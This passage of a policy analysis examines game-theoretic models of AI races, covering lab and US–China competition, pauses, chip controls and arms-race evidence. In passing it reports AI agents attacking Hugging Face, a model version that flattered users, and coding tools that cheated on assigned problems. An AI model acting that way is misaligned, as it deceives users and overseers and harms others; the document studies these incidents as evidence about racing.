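The importance of the prize is partly an assumption. Gan had no measurement of κ, which represents how much speed improves a laboratory's odds, and chose the value that makes the three laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research.

### One laboratory's restraint

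If one laboratory alone adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds everyone. With three laboratories, rivals respond to a small restraint by slowing down if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins, and by speeding up if it is worth less.

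OpenAI has also argued, in its blueprint for federal rules, that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that firms may want industry-wide rules for selfish reasons, because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

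### More safety work and the White House Accord

A rule can also require more safety work without limiting speed. If every laboratory has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk falls from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common speed limit lowers it to 4%. The safety requirement alone reduces risk much less because safety research makes speed less dangerous, so the laboratories race faster, as in Stafford and colleagues' work on risk compensation. The laboratories put the remaining 75% of their computing power into capability research and leave none for customers. The model probably exaggerates this response because it leaves out companies' need for revenue.

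The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a rule of this kind. Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

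*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concludes that the accord will not slow the race, even if its four promises become law, because each laboratory would still gain as much from speeding up as before. This conclusion follows almost directly from the model's assumption that audits can improve safety but cannot affect speed. In practice, an auditor might delay a dangerous training run. Auditors could also help rivals see each other's hidden progress, which makes joint pacing easier to sustain in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. However, the accord does not require companies to publish audit results.

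In this model, complete openness would slow the laboratories as much as the common rule does. If each laboratory published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and each would face the full danger of the progress it caused. But real companies publish late and keep some research private. The model also leaves out the help that their publications give foreign rivals.

### The number of firms and what they can spend

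Adding laboratories makes racing worse in the same model. The risk is 53% with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. Each laboratory keeps its own computing power in these cases, so adding one increases the industry's total computing power.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms and find that the firms move resources from safety to speed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, extra teams could sometimes lower the risk.

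The model also has a critical market size, below which firms expect to gain from AGI. In larger markets, they expect to lose from it but race anyway because a disaster would hurt them whether or not they took part, much as in Tan's "suicide region".

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In an industry below the critical size, it can also lower the risk, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above that size, it raises the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore make a crowded industry safer and a concentrated one more dangerous. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the paper's three authors, suggested to UChicago News that governments limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. It would be hard to tell whether an industry is above or below the critical size, because firms race in both cases.

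Competition does not always speed up deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. Firms are more likely to deploy prematurely when their technologies are similar.

### When a foreign rival keeps racing

A national law could impose the common rule on every laboratory in one country, but not on a foreign follower. In Gan's second model, the follower starts six months behind and advances at the speed

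a + δG,

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the capability gap and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader or copying it. At first, 81% of its progress comes from the leader. If the leader stops and a stays constant, the follower catches up after ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months. In the baseline this takes 12 months, not six, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes.

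The slow pace that suits three laboratories with no foreign rival is therefore unsafe for the leading country. If the leader's research share were 0.06%, the follower would overtake it after about 13.6 months. The leader needs a share of at least 0.85% to stay ahead until it finishes.

The table shows how rules in the leading country affect the global risk when the follower races. In the second and third columns, the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by stopping the other's programme. In the last column, each country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes.

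| Rule in the leading country | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Part that comes from the follower | Global risk if both run to completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 47 points | 99% |
| Researchers may use only older AI models | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| 25% of computing power for safety, same speed | 57% | 16 points | 99% |
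| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| 12-month pause with continued safety research | 29% | 10 points | 94% |

The risk ceiling cuts the leader's own risk from 75% to 65% but raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The rule about older models cuts the leader's own risk to 68% but raises the global risk to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when its AI is most capable. This gives the follower time to nearly catch up, so two very dangerous programmes run side by side for longer before either finishes. A fixed limit on research spending spreads the delay over the whole period, and a pause at the start delays the leader when the danger is lowest.

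This is a serious objection to the AI Futures Project's preferred timing. The project wants most of the slowdown to come late, when haste is most dangerous and AI can help most with safety research. But it would also relax the risk limit if China accelerated, whereas the ceiling in Gan's simulation stays fixed whatever the follower does.

If both countries run to completion, the two rules no longer raise the risk, but most of the other rules help much less. A disaster is almost certain without any rule, and even the 12-month pause lowers the risk only to 94%. The risk is lowest, at 67%, when the leader is slowest, using 0.85% of its computing power for capability research and 25% for safety. This is partly because the follower has more time for its own safety research. Anyone who claims that domestic safety rules backfire therefore needs evidence both that the winner would end the danger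 from the other side and that the rules would slow the leader late in the race.

### Which results survive other assumptions

A common rule still does better than a race among laboratories under most of the changes that Gan tried. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%. If the dangerous period lasts from 9 to 36 months at full speed, with κ unchanged, the risk is 66% to 79% under racing and 4% to 10% under the common rule.

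The claim that the prize is the main reason for racing is less robust. At a full-speed risk of 25%, the prize accounts for 44% of the gap on average, so the shared danger matters more. At risks below about 12%, no value of κ makes the three laboratories spend exactly half their computing power on capability research, because they would spend more than half even if speed did not affect the prize. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%, although they were not asked to assume a full-speed race.

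Delay helps only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. If it made none, slower development would just add months of exposure, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down. The common rule also maximises the laboratories' joint profits, which don't include what everyone else would lose from a disaster or gain from better AI, so its 0.06% research share is not a recommendation for society.

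### Domestic rules as a first step

Supporters of domestic rules can reply that the rules need not stay limited to one country. The AI Futures Project would start with American rules and extend them into an international agreement. In Gan's model, such an agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause. If the danger ends once the first country finishes, a 12-month pause leaves a risk of 29% when only the leader pauses and 27% when both do. But the leader cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without losing its lead, while a joint pause can last 24 months and lower the risk to 7%. If both countries go on to finish, the 24-month pause still leaves a risk of 79%.

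A joint pause also becomes harder to maintain. Computing power keeps growing, so a follower that secretly resumed work could catch up in 12 months at the start but in under six months after two years. In an example with invented payoffs, each country gets 2.5 from a joint pause, 3.2 from cheating without a response and 1 from an open race. If inspectors discover cheating at a rate of m per month and the cheat needs w months to succeed, honesty pays when

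exp(−mw) × (3.2 − 1) ≤ 2.5 − 1,

which means that m must be at least 0.383/w. But inspections cost each country 27m, and a country gains only 1.5 from avoiding the race, so it won't pay for an m above 0.056. Both conditions hold only while cheating takes at least 6.9 months, which stops being true after month 18.9. Inspections at half the cost would keep the pause going until month 31.8. Domestic rules could help here if they trained auditors and tested ways to check how companies use their computing power.

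One country's safety rules may also spread to others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that certifies national rules, and a ban on selling advanced chips to countries without certified rules. This gives other governments a reason to adopt such rules, but only if they want the chips. China's restrictions on importing H20 chips suggest that access to chips may be too weak an incentive to persuade the most important rival.

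Spreading safety knowledge could matter more than spreading rules. If both countries run to completion, and the leader spends 7.7% of its computing power on capability research and 25% on safety, the global risk is 90%. If the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the global risk falls to 35%.

The AI Futures Project adds that American rules would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy. The simulation includes this effect, since most of the follower's early progress comes from the leader. The risk ceiling still raises global risk in the simulation, so slowing the follower does not offset the harm of a badly timed rule.

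Other supporters argue that safety doesn't have to slow development much. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid overregulation for now, build up their ability to regulate, and adopt measures that lower risk without meaningfully affecting innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules can even help innovation by reducing uncertainty. But much of the research he cites concerns environmental regulation, and it may not apply to AI. A carmaker that meets an emissions standard a year late doesn't permanently lose its market, whereas AI companies fear that a year's delay would be decisive.

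Such a rule might lower the global risk from 80% to 57% without shortening the leader's lead, as in the table's row for more safety work at the same speed. This assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger. The simulation also treats the leading country as a single developer. If its laboratories responded to safer technology by racing faster, as they do in the other model, they would cancel part of the benefit.

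## How far real states behave like the players in the models

Most race models share several simplifications. They treat a whole country as a single developer, and they assume that players believe the first to arrive gains a decisive advantage, lose speed whenever they add safety, suffer equally from a disaster, and have a fixed level of hostility toward each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues build all of these assumptions into their model explicitly. Some of the models' predictions change where real governments differ from the players.

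### Do governments think the first to arrive wins?

American officials often talk as if states behave like the players in the models. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects several examples. The federal AI Action Plan of 2025 compares AI with the space race. Vice President Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which is almost exactly the trade-off the models describe.

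The Action Plan itself, however, describes a prize that goes to whoever has the largest AI ecosystem, and a country can have the largest without being the first to build anything in particular.

American policy has also seemed poorly suited to winning a decisive race. In September 2025, Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that cuts to science funding and measures that deter skilled immigrants were among the most damaging things the Trump administration had done to American competitiveness. Washington had also provisionally approved huge data centres with Nvidia chips in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, two autocracies with close ties to China. The Gulf deals could still fit a race, because they offer American companies land and energy that are hard to get at home, but the cuts to science are harder to explain that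 way.

Toner saw little evidence that China's leaders shared Silicon Valley's conviction that AGI was close. She said China was pursuing both general-purpose AI and practical uses, the latter through a plan called "AI Plus". In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of expert essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller thinks China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy the results through espionage, and then put the technology to better use.

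Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, so Beijing's view may be changing. China's behaviour is hard to interpret in any case, because chip controls have limited its computing power, and a government that wanted to sprint but couldn't might look much like one that didn't want to.

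### The claim that there is no race

The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that governments would be wrong to believe in a decisive advantage. In their view, AI competition has no finish line, so a country could win for good only by using a temporary lead to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. They think anyone who wants this should say so openly.

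They also argue that a leader who speeds up often helps its rivals. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Companies also copy one another by training on a rival's outputs. Anthropic said three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models, in what it described as copying campaigns.

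Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technological leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those leads depend on factories, enormous investment and practical know-how, which are much harder to copy than an algorithm.

The o1 example supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. Toner pointed out that OpenAI soon released much stronger successors, and in September 2025 she estimated the Chinese lag at about nine months or more. Rivals can copy each advance and still remain behind. A lead of a few months would be worth little under ordinary progress, but could be worth a great deal if AI began to improve itself rapidly. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting advantage, because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become bottlenecks. Their paper predates Amodei's September report that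 AI was speeding up its own development. That report makes rapid self-improvement, which they treat as an exception, more important.

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, the political scientist James Fearon gives another reason for doubt. A country with nuclear weapons can respond to an AI-equipped enemy by disconnecting its command systems from networks, adding decoys, or smuggling bombs past a missile defence. The enemy could never test a disarming first strike before launching it. Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first would not bring a military advantage large enough to justify a panicked race. He explicitly leaves aside the danger that AI escapes human control.

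Governments might still race even if these arguments are correct. Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. If leaders came to agree with Fearon, they would expect a smaller advantage from winning, and every model in which that advantage drives haste would predict more caution.

It also matters which government believes the race is decisive. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by the laggard's enmity. The following example applies that formula but is not from the paper. Suppose the United States leads by 0.3, and China sees only an ordinary commercial prize, so its enmity is 0.3. The United States can then choose full safety. If it wrongly thinks China's enmity is 1, it lowers its safety level to 0.3 and accepts a 70% risk of disaster to stay ahead of a rival that had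 nothing to gain by overtaking.

### One state with many players

Race models usually give each state a single set of preferences, which is hard to reconcile with Toner's account of American chip policy. She told Wiblin that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" on what the export controls were for. Hurting China was one of the few aims that politicians shared, so a measure could win support without anyone defining success. She thinks the best original case was for controlling chipmaking equipment, which would slow China's own industry. Attention then moved to finished chips, and officials implemented the equipment controls badly. A single player trying to widen the gap with China would have paid more attention to which measure widened it most.

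Toner attributes the Trump administration's inconsistency to factions with different priorities, which do not always settle on one policy. Rendall and colleagues point out that in early 2025, the administration targeted recently hired federal staff to cut costs, and these staff included most of the government's AI workers. A few months later, the White House published its plan to win the AI race.

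Companies have their own aims too. Industry lobbyists used competition with China to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to Arbel and Tokson. But Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, the rival that another part of the industry cites as the reason for lighter regulation.

China's AI industry is more centrally controlled, but its government doesn't always treat AI as a priority either. According to Toner, the United States sent technical experts to talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, while China sent diplomats who specialised in America and knew almost nothing about AI. It is hard to tell from one meeting whether this reflected a decision by China's leaders or only the habits of its foreign ministry.

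Treating a state as a single player could still be a reasonable shortcut if its internal arguments produced steady results. They mostly do when it comes to hostility toward rivals. Both Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, and Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate's Democrats, have warned about losing to China on AI. The United States is fairly consistent in wanting to stay ahead of China, but its policies for doing so are much less consistent.

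A state's restraint is harder to trust when the state is divided. In the trust dilemma from the opening section, a player should be careful only if it is more than two thirds sure that its rival will be careful too. If it is 90% sure that the rival's leaders want restraint, but only 70% sure that the rival's agencies and companies would then comply, the chance of restraint is 63%. That is below the threshold, so the player should hurry. Reassurance between presidents may therefore fail even when both are sincere, and a race between companies can continue after both governments have lost interest in it.

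### Does safety slow developers down?

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gives the most direct evidence that AI companies trade safety for speed when they compete, in his contribution to Kreps and colleagues' collection. By 2025, companies gave outsiders a few days to a few weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also each had a written policy saying they might relax their safeguards if competitors did, which would make little sense if the safeguards put them at no competitive disadvantage.

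Shorter testing could just mean that companies had become better at testing. Brundage answers that if this were the whole explanation, they would also be fixing more known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and widely used coding tools, including Anthropic's, sometimes cheated on the problems they were given. This is a sensible check, but he doesn't count how many problems companies fixed in either period, and the newer models were more complicated to test.

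Safety clearly delayed development when OpenAI paused after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but the pause also shows that neglecting safety can cause delays later. The same is true of the withdrawn model. Some safety work also improves the product directly, since a coding tool that fakes its solutions is of little use to programmers.

Precautions against rare disasters are less likely to pay for themselves. Brundage cites an estimate by RAND researchers that leading AI companies were years away from being able to stop sophisticated government hackers, although the companies expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. Customers don't immediately notice good protection against spies, so a company in a hurry has a reason to postpone it.

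The models can include safety measures that don't slow a team down. Armstrong and colleagues' two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, public information and an enmity of 1. If safety instead slowed a team only above a level of 0.5, and by the usual amount from there, neither team could gain speed by going below 0.5, so the leader could choose 0.8 and still win. The risk would fall from 70% to 20%. A common rule that held both teams to at least 0.5 would achieve the same reduction, but someone would have to enforce it. Advocates who want safer races without a treaty therefore have some reason to fund research that makes AI both safer and more useful.

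### Who suffers from a disaster, and who expects one

Everyone would suffer if AI escaped human control completely, but many accidents would do most of their damage in one place. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both local and widespread harm with examples from biology. By their count, an anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons laboratory killed more than 100 people in Sverdlovsk. The influenza epidemic of 1977–78, which probably also began in a laboratory, spread across many countries.

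In Armstrong and colleagues' public-information model, the leader is more careful when a disaster would hurt only the winner. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 if a disaster would hurt everyone, but 0.8 if it would leave the loser no worse off than an ordinary defeat. This is because the laggard then has less reason to take the lead away from a careless rival. The usual assumption of shared harm therefore makes races look more dangerous than they would be if the main threat were local accidents.

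Leaders also have to believe in the danger, and there is little evidence that they do. Toner saw very little agreement between governments on whether AGI was possible soon or would pose major risks. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it. Hegseth did acknowledge a risk in his remark about imperfect alignment, but he treated it as secondary.

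The US and Chinese governments have shown some signs of shared concern. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, and in 2026 the two governments set up a hotline for AI incidents. Fearon thinks they could also find a common interest in keeping AI-designed biological weapons away from terrorists. But a government can support all of these without believing that its own most advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

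Whether restraint is in each state's own interest depends heavily on how safe its leaders think haste is. In the game where two equal rivals choose between care and haste, they face a prisoner's dilemma once the chance that haste is safe exceeds 1 − e/2, where e is enmity. If leaders think haste is 70% safe, they are in a trust dilemma at any enmity up to 0.6. If they think it is 99% safe, they are in a prisoner's dilemma at any enmity above 0.02. Two friendly governments that see little danger in haste could therefore race in a situation where more hostile governments would hold back because they feared an accident.

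### Hostility that the race creates

Enmity is a fixed input in the models, but relations between Washington and Beijing change with events. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, nearly all talks between the two governments stopped. Toner told Wiblin that China uses its refusal to talk as a bargaining chip because it knows the Americans usually want to talk more than it does. The suspension may therefore have been partly a tactic.

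Chinese conduct has also changed American attitudes. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that China would stop stealing trade secrets to benefit its companies. Most observers think the theft stopped only briefly, and Toner hears a lot of scepticism from American diplomats about the value of negotiating with China. This episode damaged trust that China would keep an agreement, which is separate from how much the United States would mind China winning the race safely.

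Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of an AI race can create the rivalry it describes. Each country sees the other's investment as aggressive and invests more in response, which appears to confirm the other's fear. Beijing's angry reactions to chip controls and to Amodei's essay fit this argument. However, Arbel and Tokson offer no measurements of hostility, and older disputes, such as the one over Taiwan, would sustain some of it even without an AI race.

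A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows what their argument would imply. Take two teams with µ = 1 and no information about capabilities, so that each chooses a safety level of 1/(2e), up to a maximum of 1. Suppose that each team's enmity is 0.4 if its rival is fully careful, and rises as the rival cuts safety:

e = 0.4 + 1.2(1 − s).

Two stable outcomes are then possible. If both teams choose full safety, enmity stays at 0.4, full safety remains the best choice, and there is no risk. If both choose a safety level of 0.5, enmity rises to 1, which makes 0.5 the best choice, and the risk is 50%. Teams that start above a safety level of about 0.83 move toward the first outcome, and those that start below it move toward the second.

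The numbers are invented, but a model with fixed hostility can't produce this result. If hostility does respond to the race, a small provocation or reassurance could have lasting effects near the dividing line but would matter little far from it.

### Arms races and war

Political scientists have spent decades testing whether arms races lead to war. Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each side's military spending was growing before the dispute, and multiplied the two rates so the result would be high only if both were arming quickly. Disputes that followed such a race nearly always ended in war, and other disputes hardly ever did.

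Critics could not reproduce Wallace's measure, and objected that he had counted many pairs of countries from the two world wars as separate cases. When Paul Diehl repeated the test in 1983 with a different measure, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, then tried several measures of arms races on several sets of disputes and found a significant link in all of them, even without the contested world war cases. In many of the arms races that Wallace and Diehl had classed as peaceful, the countries also fought each other within five years.

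| Test | Disputes after an arms race that led to war | Other disputes that led to war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample, one of several tests | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Horn's doctoral dissertation, *Arms races and the international system*, also found only a moderate link between arms races and war, and concluded that racing makes war slightly more likely. These studies suggest that arms races are associated with a higher risk of war, but that most disputes that follow an arms race still end without war.

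The studies can't show that arms races cause wars, because countries that already expect to fight have good reason to arm, so hostility could explain both. Wallace thought arms races were at least a useful early warning. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Sample found no extra risk of war from nuclear build-ups or from arms races between bitter rivals, and the United States and China may resemble those cases more than the average arms race.

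None of this research measures how much safety a state gives up. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a state can control the risks of its own research much more than it can control whether war breaks out, so evidence about one may not apply to the other. The studies are more relevant to the worry that an AI race could end in war than to the prediction that racers will cut corners on safety.

### Simulated races

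Role-playing games come closer to the situation in the models. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on three lead facilitators' recollections of 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players took the parts of the American and Chinese governments and of companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, and competed to build transformative AI. An independent interviewer questioned the facilitators about the patterns they had noticed.

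In the games, players who ran companies often stressed safety when talking to governments but gave it low priority internally. This agrees with the models' central prediction and suggests that a company's public commitments are a poor measure of its safety level. Several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, which fits badly with a race for a single prize. Theft of models or algorithms was among the most common events, as Arbel and Tokson would expect.

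The games also support doubts about treating states as single players. American elections often disrupted long-term plans, and governments tended to react slowly to what companies had already done. When the players split into national blocs, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, an option most race models omit. Players rarely managed to cooperate unless governments stepped in, and deception was common even under an agreement.

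The facilitators came to think that success depends on an agreement protecting the independence of both democratic and authoritarian governments. In the models' terms, such an agreement would lower enmity by making defeat less frightening.

These results are weak evidence about real governments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues rely on the memories of three people who ran the game, and they report what "often" or "generally" happened without giving counts for their main findings. The game is partly meant to make players aware of catastrophic AI risks, and its rules start them off in something like a race, so it can't show whether a race would arise by itself. A better test would vary the capability gap or what players know about their rivals, and record how much each team spends on safety. Even that test would be limited, because players lose nothing real when they gamble with a fictional world.

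### What the expert essays add

The five papers in Kreps and colleagues' collection, which RAND and Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania commissioned, make arguments but present no new data. They are useful for testing the models mainly because the experts disagree about what drives the danger. Sarah Kreps thinks governments are most likely to miscalculate during a long period before AGI when nobody knows what rivals can do, so faster and more visible progress could be safer. Brundage thinks speed is the problem because it leads developers to cut corners.

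Race models can represent both views, but they usually include only one danger at a time. Kreps is mainly concerned with wars that start through misunderstanding, while Brundage is also concerned with accidents. A policy that made AI progress faster and more open could make such wars less likely and accidents more likely.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe question whether governments could verify each other's restraint. Military and civilian AI systems often look the same from outside, so inspectors would need access to military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI recognisable, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. These standards would help a state judge its rival's intentions, but they wouldn't reveal how carefully the rival had tested a civilian system that could cause the same disaster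 as a military one.

Of the five papers, only Brundage's reports observed changes in safety practices as competition increased. Those changes were at companies, and no comparable record exists for governments.

### Which assumptions the evidence strains most

The assumption that each state is one rational player has the least support. Toner's account of the chip controls, the technology industry's mixed interests and the behaviour of players in the simulations are all evidence against it, and the only clear evidence for it is the steady American hostility towards China.

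The assumption about disaster comes next. The worst AI disasters probably would harm everyone, but there is little sign that leaders in either country base their decisions on that danger. The assumption that enmity is fixed ranks third. Few people would defend it as literally true, but the evidence that AI policy in particular has changed the level of enmity consists mostly of arguments and a few diplomatic episodes.

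The assumption that states believe in a decisive advantage is less doubtful, at least for Washington, where officials often express that belief even if they don't always act on it. It would be more doubtful for Beijing alone. The evidence best supports the assumption that safety work slows development. Some safety work saves as much time as it takes, but companies' shorter testing periods and OpenAI's pause suggest that much of it does not.

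Ranking the failures by how much they damage the predictions would give a different order. Factions and lobbying mainly make the predictions less precise. But if enmity responds to the race, the same policy can lead to either full safety or a 50% risk, depending on where the rivals start.

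## What the models imply for the value of governance advocacy

A race model tells an advocate how strongly the risk of disaster responds to each quantity, such as the capability gap (Δ) or enmity (e). The advocate then has to estimate how far a policy would move those quantities. For small changes,

change in risk = the sum, over every quantity the policy moves, of (how far the quantity moves × how strongly risk responds to it).

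In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, the risk is 1 − Δ/e when the gap (Δ) is smaller than enmity (e). If Δ is 0.30 and e is 0.60, the risk is 50%. Widening the gap by 0.01 from there lowers the risk by about 1.7 percentage points, and raising enmity by 0.01 raises it by about 0.8.

The sum can mislead when the changes are large. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the risk jumps once enmity is high enough for the laggard to gamble, so it is safer to compare the model's solutions with and without the policy. If racing also increases hostility, as it may, a small initial change can keep growing. The sum covers only the risk of disaster, so an advocate who also cares about who wins has to value that separately.

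### Chip controls with two possible reactions

Suppose the US government is considering tighter chip controls, and an advocate thinks China might either mostly tolerate them or resent them and spend so much more on its own chips that the gap hardly widens. The calculation below is new, not a result that Armstrong and colleagues published, and its numbers are invented.

| | Gap (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
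| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new controls | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Controls, mild reaction | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 42.9% |
| Controls, strong reaction | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 56% |

The controls lower the risk by 7.1 points if the reaction is mild, because the gap then grows by a larger percentage than enmity does. They raise it by 6 points if the reaction is strong, so they lower the expected risk only if the mild reaction is more than 46% likely.

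The evidence on how chip controls have affected Chinese hostility is thin, so any single probability of a mild reaction is hard to defend. An advocate might be able to give only a range of 30% to 60%, which philosophers call an imprecise credence. At 30%, the controls raise expected risk by 2.1 points, and at 60% they lower it by 1.9 points.

These figures describe the effect of the policy itself, and an advocate usually only changes the chance that it is adopted. Someone who raises the chance of the controls from 40% to 41% is responsible for a hundredth of their effect, so the range shrinks to about 0.02 points in either direction. The advocate's effect has the same sign as the policy's.

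The scaling doesn't apply to the campaign's own side effects, though, because people hear its speeches whether or not the policy passes. Suppose the advocate is certain that the reaction would be mild. Raising the chance of the controls by one percentage point then lowers the expected risk by 0.07 points. But if the campaign's speeches about China raise Beijing's enmity from 0.600 to 0.601, that adds 0.08 points to the risk, so the campaign does slightly more harm than good even though the policy itself would lower the risk.

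### Acting on a best guess

People who want to maximise expected value usually settle on one probability and act on it. If their best guess is 50%, the controls are worth supporting because they lower the expected risk by 0.6 points, but at 45% the controls raise it by 0.1 points. Few people could explain why they believe one of these numbers rather than the other.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, has answered several critics who defend best guesses. One argued that the evidence may support a precise probability even if nobody can describe how to find it. DiGiovanni replied that he counts intuitions that are hard to put into words as reasons too, and still finds it arbitrary to choose one precise number over another.

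Another critic proposed keeping the range and acting on its midpoint. In the chip example the midpoint is 45%, so someone following this rule would narrowly oppose the controls. DiGiovanni objects that the ends of such a range can be just as vague as the single number they replace. This matters in the chip example, where raising the low end from 30% to 35% would move the midpoint to 47.5%, and someone following the rule would then support the controls.

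An advocate can still reasonably use a best guess when small changes to it wouldn't change the answer. If good evidence from past controls put the chance of a mild reaction between 60% and 90%, for example, the controls would be the better choice anywhere in that range.

### Treating the sign as undetermined

Someone who keeps the whole range needs a rule for acting on it. The most common is the maximality rule, which permits an option unless some alternative does better at every probability in the range. With a range of 30% to 60%, the rule permits the advocate to support the controls or leave them alone.

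This differs from a tie, which any small extra benefit would break. If the controls also lowered the risk by half a point in some other way, their effect would range from 1.6 points worse to 2.4 points better, and the rule would still permit both choices. An extra benefit would have to exceed 2.1 points to settle the choice.

In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) applied this reasoning to charity in general. He argued that the indirect effects of people's actions are overwhelmingly important and inscrutable, and that if the maximality rule is right, many of effective altruism's rankings of good causes are hard to justify.

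DiGiovanni goes further with an argument from unawareness, which he restates in *Cluelessness*. There are possibilities that people have not thought of or have pictured only roughly. He thinks people can prefer one action to another for the good of everyone only if they expect that they would also prefer it without human limits on their reasoning. But their picture of the far future is so coarse that any such expectation depends on arbitrary choices about how to count what they have missed. If so, neither action is better than the other, and they are not equally good either.

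On this view, the chip example is far too optimistic, because it includes only two reactions and two quantities, and the advocate already knows about all of them. Including others would widen the range.

DiGiovanni has cited early warnings about AI as a case in which people who thought they were doing good had missed something important. A reader disputed this in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session with him. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had coined the phrase "attention hazard" in 2011, and the reader remembered hearing in 2015 that a prominent AI safety group did more harm than good for this reason. The reader concluded that people had misjudged a known risk, not overlooked it. DiGiovanni answered that they knew of the risk only in outline, and gave it too little weight because they could not picture how it would come about. Both accounts lead to much the same warning for users of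 race models, who may know, for instance, that rhetoric about the stakes can raise enmity without knowing by how much.

The argument is weaker for advocates with near-term aims. Another reader in the same session suggested that unforeseen possibilities may matter much less over the next 10 to 50 years than over the far future. An advocate who wants to protect people alive today from an AI disaster in the coming decade has better grounds for using a race model than one who wants to improve the next million years.

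DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't support stopping advocacy either, because if nobody can compare advocating with doing nothing, nobody can call doing nothing the safer choice. He accepts the same result for other work, and denies that trying to prevent AI misalignment is clearly better for the world than studying an irrelevant branch of academic philosophy. Many readers will take this as evidence that one of his premises is wrong, though it is hard to say which.

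### Looking for work that helps in every model

An advocate who accepts some of this may avoid choosing between the models by looking for work that lowers risk in every plausible one. Good candidates include correcting an exaggerated estimate of a rival and advocating a limit that actually binds every racer.

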